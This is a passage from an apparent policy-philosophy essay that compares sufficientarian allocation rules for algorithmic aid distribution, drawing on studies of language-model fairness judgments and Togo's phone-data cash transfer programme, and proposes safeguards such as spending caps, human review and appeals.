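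Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, studied how language models divide resources when nobody gives them a principle. They had 20 models hand out tasks to 12 smaller models, and treated each task as an opportunity that benefits its recipient. They scored equality from 0, when one recipient gets everything, to 1, when all get the same. Choosing recipients at random scored 0.82. The language models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, because most favoured the more productive recipients. Limiting the length of the models' output made the allocations less equal, while threats or temptations in the prompt could make the allocations more equal. The recipients were computer programs with no needs, so this is only weak evidence of how the same models would treat poor people, and newer models may behave differently.

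Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that models' divisions did not match people's preferences, and that some models answered very differently when choosing from a menu than when proposing a division. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared models with 150 people who judged whether their own share of some treasure was acceptable. The models set stricter standards than the people did, and each gave the same answer as the matching person only 55 to 67 percent of the time. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large. Han and colleagues also analysed the reasoning of three models and found that the standard of fairness depended mainly on the wording of the question. They did not test any standard based on need.

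A model could not learn a single principle by copying existing institutions. *Street-Level AI* (2025) points out that homelessness services put the most vulnerable households first, whereas medical triage often favours the patients who would improve most. Anyone who wants an allocator to follow a sufficiency rule therefore has to specify the rule, including what to do when people's claims conflict.

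### Measurement errors in Togo

Togo's Novissi programme shows how often an allocator can be wrong about who lacks enough. The government launched it in April 2020 to send emergency payments to people's mobile phones during the pandemic. When it expanded the programme to rural areas, it had no register of who was poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped it choose recipients in two steps, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They first used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative districts. They then trained an algorithm on survey answers and phone records to predict each phone subscriber's daily consumption, and the programme paid the people with the lowest predictions.

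The budget was enough for 29 percent of the people in these cantons, which set the threshold at about $1.18 a day. In the phone survey, 76 percent of people were below the international poverty line of $1.90, so even perfect predictions would have excluded many people who were poor by that standard.

The predictions missed 53 percent of the poorest 29 percent, while the other methods available to the government would have missed between 59 and 78 percent. In a simulated national programme, the phone method missed 50 percent. A well-calibrated proxy means test would have missed 37 percent, but Togo lacked the data to run one. The 53 percent figure is approximate because Aiken and colleagues had to use another estimate to identify the poorest people in the rural survey, and that estimate captured only about half of the variation in consumption.

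They found no sign that the algorithm systematically excluded women or particular ethnic groups. A check that compared groups might therefore have approved a system that missed half of the poorest people. It would also have overlooked people who were excluded before the algorithm ran. In rural Togo, 71 percent of men had a phone but only 33 percent of women did, and nobody could register without access to one.

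A later evaluation suggests that the payments did some good. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, randomly assigned 27,673 eligible people to receive about $13 to $15.50 a month for five months, while another 21,410 had to wait. Surveys found small improvements in food security and mental health, of 0.06 and 0.07 standard deviations, but estimates based on phone records did not reproduce them. The algorithm had selected everyone in the trial, so the results do not cover the people it missed.

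This failure is a problem for sufficientarians who care about welfare or capabilities rather than money. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods in four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 would be perfect, was as high as 0.59 for an index of household assets, but no higher than 0.17 for food security and 0.23 for mental health. An allocator that relies on phone records is least accurate about the things many sufficientarians think people should have enough of.

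### Five tests

The tests below compare four rules, with the threshold at 100:

- The headcount rule gets as many people as possible to 100.
- The shortfall rule minimises the total of the squared shortfalls and ignores gains above 100.
- The lexical rule does the same, but favours the worse off above 100 once nobody's shortfall can be reduced.
- The weighted rule uses the bent curve that illustrated the shift thesis.

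| Test | Headcount | Shortfall | Lexical | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not everyone can reach 100 | Fails badly | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| One person could absorb the budget | Fails badly if she can reach 100 | Fails badly if everyone else has enough | Fails badly | May refuse very costly cases |
| People near 100 are cheapest to move | Fails badly | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone is above 100 | Gives no guidance | Gives no guidance | Passes only if the data are certain | Passes |
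| The threshold is wrong | Fails badly | Fails badly | Fails badly | Fails mildly |

**Not everyone can reach the threshold.** Suppose three people are at 20, 60 and 90. Bringing them all to 100 would take 130 units, but the government has overestimated its budget and has only 50. The headcount rule brings the two nearest people to 100 and leaves the third at 20. The other rules raise people from the bottom, which produces 65, 65 and 90. Because of the budget error, the worst-off person ends up 80 units below the threshold under the headcount rule and 35 below it under the others.

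The total of unsquared shortfalls again produces a tie, but uncertainty can help. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) proves that when officials can only estimate people's consumption, minimising the expected total also minimises the highest poverty rate among groups of people who look alike in the data.

**One person's needs could absorb the whole budget.** Suppose Carol is at 90, and the entire budget could either raise her by one unit or raise 10,000 people from 150 to 160. The shortfall and lexical rules spend everything on Carol. The headcount rule gives her nothing because one more unit would still leave her without enough, but it would spend everything on her if she were at 99. On the weighted rule, her unit counts for 1.9 and the other people's gains count for about 64,500 in total.

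Widerquist expected illness and accidents to use up the budget in this way, but poor measurement could do so too. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that reducing extreme poverty from 13 to 1 percent in 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year. To reach every poor person, governments would have to pay almost everybody, because they can't tell exactly who is poor. Paying everyone the full poverty line would cost about five times as much. Lexical priority would require governments to do this before spending anything to help people who have enough.

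The weighted rule can make the opposite mistake. If Carol were at 10 and her treatment were just as expensive, the rule would still deny it to her. Nowak warns of a system that decides that helping the most vulnerable is "not cost-effective", and a weighted rule can do this if its weights are too flat. Denying them help harms fewer people than exhausting the budget, but it may harm them severely.

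**People near the threshold need the least to reach it.** Suppose we have 50 units, ten people are at 95 and one is at 20. The headcount rule brings the ten to the threshold, much as Chicago's teachers concentrated on pupils who could pass. The other rules raise the one person to 70. Under the weighted rule, helping her scores 298 and helping the ten scores 61, so the result would change only if we added a bonus of about 24 or more for each person who reached the threshold.

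With noisy data, the headcount rule may not even minimise the number of people below the line. To apply it, an allocator must estimate how many people are at each level just below the line, which is harder than estimating how far below it people are likely to be. In the simulations in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, payments designed to minimise the number of poor people cost at least as much as payments designed to minimise the total shortfall, for the same reduction in the number of poor people.

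**Everyone is already above the threshold.** Suppose that one person is at 110, another is at 300, and we have 50 units to give to either. The headcount and shortfall rules rank the two options equally. Frankfurt could accept that, but a computer program still has to choose, and it might favour whoever comes first in the database. The weighted rule favours the person at 110, with a score of 37 against 15 for the other person.

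The lexical rule helps the same person if it is certain that both have enough. But estimates never make this certain, so, as with small risks, an allocator that relies on them never applies its principle for people above the threshold.

Ignoring gains above the threshold matters less when more people are poor. In the 34 countries, payments that minimised the total shortfall did only 1 percent worse than payments that maximised the average logarithm of consumption, a measure that gives more weight to gains for poorer people. In a rich country, the same rule would not settle most decisions.

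**The threshold is set wrongly.** Suppose the right threshold is 100 but officials set it at 80. We can give one unit to someone at 79 or 15 units to someone at 85. The headcount, shortfall and lexical rules all favour giving the one unit, even though the 15 units would bring the person at 85 to the right threshold. The weighted curve still favours the person at 85, by 13 to 1, even if we move its bend to 80.

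Setting the threshold too high mainly wastes money, and under lexical priority the waste can be large. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, replacing the World Bank's old poverty line with its new one raises the cost of reducing poverty to 1 percent by 64 percent. A government that gave absolute priority to people below the line would have to find that extra money, no matter what else it had to cut.

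Among the other mixed views, critical-level sufficientarianism and Casal's compromise with luck egalitarianism can also use the whole budget and are just as sensitive to a misplaced threshold. Prospect utilitarianism, which favours people near the threshold, fails the third test.

### Which rule fails least badly

The weighted rule fails least badly as long as the good comes in degrees and the curve falls steeply enough to protect people far below the threshold. The curve also has to bend at the threshold rather than drop, because a drop would bring back some of the harm from setting the threshold in the wrong place. If a medicine works only in full doses and doctors know the dose, the headcount rule does just as well. If most people are far below the threshold, the shortfall rule does nearly as well and is simpler.

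A smooth prioritarian curve would also pass the tests, and it has no threshold that could be set in the wrong place. In practice, the bend is useful mainly because it gives officials a level they can explain, report on and revise.

No choice of principle corrects a false measurement. Suppose Dana is at 65 but the allocator estimates her at 105. The weighted rule then counts a unit for her as 0.95 when it should count as 4.15. She is better off than under a rule that gives her no weight, but if money is short, someone at 95 still comes first and Dana gets nothing.

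It helps if the allocator accounts for the uncertainty in its estimates. If Dana is equally likely to be at 65 or 145, a unit given to her has an average weight of 2.4, so she comes ahead of someone who is definitely at 95. Yamin (2025), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, tested a related idea in simulations based on surveys from nine African countries, where basic proxy means tests miss 72 percent of the poor on average. On the same budget, targeting that allowed for the uncertainty of each estimate reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as targeting that treated the estimates as exact.

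Even with these corrections, the weighted rule needs safeguards. One is a cap on what the allocator can spend on a single case, to limit the loss if it greatly overestimates what a treatment will achieve. Cases above the cap should go to human officials with a separate fund, because refusing them automatically would leave the people with the most expensive needs without help.

Benefits above the threshold should also keep some weight, so that an error in the threshold never reduces anyone's claim to nothing. People should review the threshold on a fixed schedule, perhaps through the democratic procedure that Timmer recommends. They should decide what counts as enough separately from what the government can afford. Otherwise a budget cut would lower the official standard of "enough", and fewer people would seem to fall short of it. They also need new surveys. In Togo, when the model or the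 phone records were about 18 months out of date, the share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 10 to 14 percent.

Finally, people need a way to challenge a refusal. Nowak's planner ranks households in a queue for human review but cannot reject anyone. This restriction is sensible, but it may not achieve much when money is short. A household at the bottom of a long queue gets nothing, just as a rejected household would, and it has no decision to appeal. To make appeals possible, officials would have to give each household an answer by a set date.

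### The case for a firm floor

The strongest objection to the weighted rule is that weights can be wrong too, and the mistakes are harder to see. When we could raise P from 20 to 80 or R from 150 to 450, square roots favoured R and logarithms favoured P. Both curves look reasonable, but if designers chose the wrong one, the allocator could turn away many people like P without breaking any rule. Under a firm floor, nobody may fall below a certain level while there is money to prevent it. An auditor can count violations, a newspaper can report them, and someone who has been refused can understand what went wrong. These checks matter even more if the allocator is a language model whose standard of fairness changes with the wording of a question.

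But a floor is easy to audit only if the auditor knows who is below it. In Novissi's own records, the poor people whom the algorithm missed appeared to be above the cutoff, and only a separate survey revealed the error. An audit of a weighted rule could use the same survey. An auditor also can't use a floor to judge who should have come first when there was too little money for everyone, which is when most of the difficult decisions arise.

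The objection does show that a weighted rule shouldn't operate alone. Designers could add a low floor, say at 30, and forbid the allocator to refuse anyone below it unless a human official agrees and records a reason. Auditors could then count those refusals. If the floor were slightly too high or too low, the main harm would be some unnecessary or missed reviews, since the floor would not give anyone absolute priority in the budget.

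This arrangement works only if the government publishes the weights, tests them on cases like P's and R's, and pays for independent surveys. A government that won't publish or test its weights would do better to use the shortfall rule with a cap on each case. That rule would neglect people just above the threshold, but everyone could see where the threshold was.
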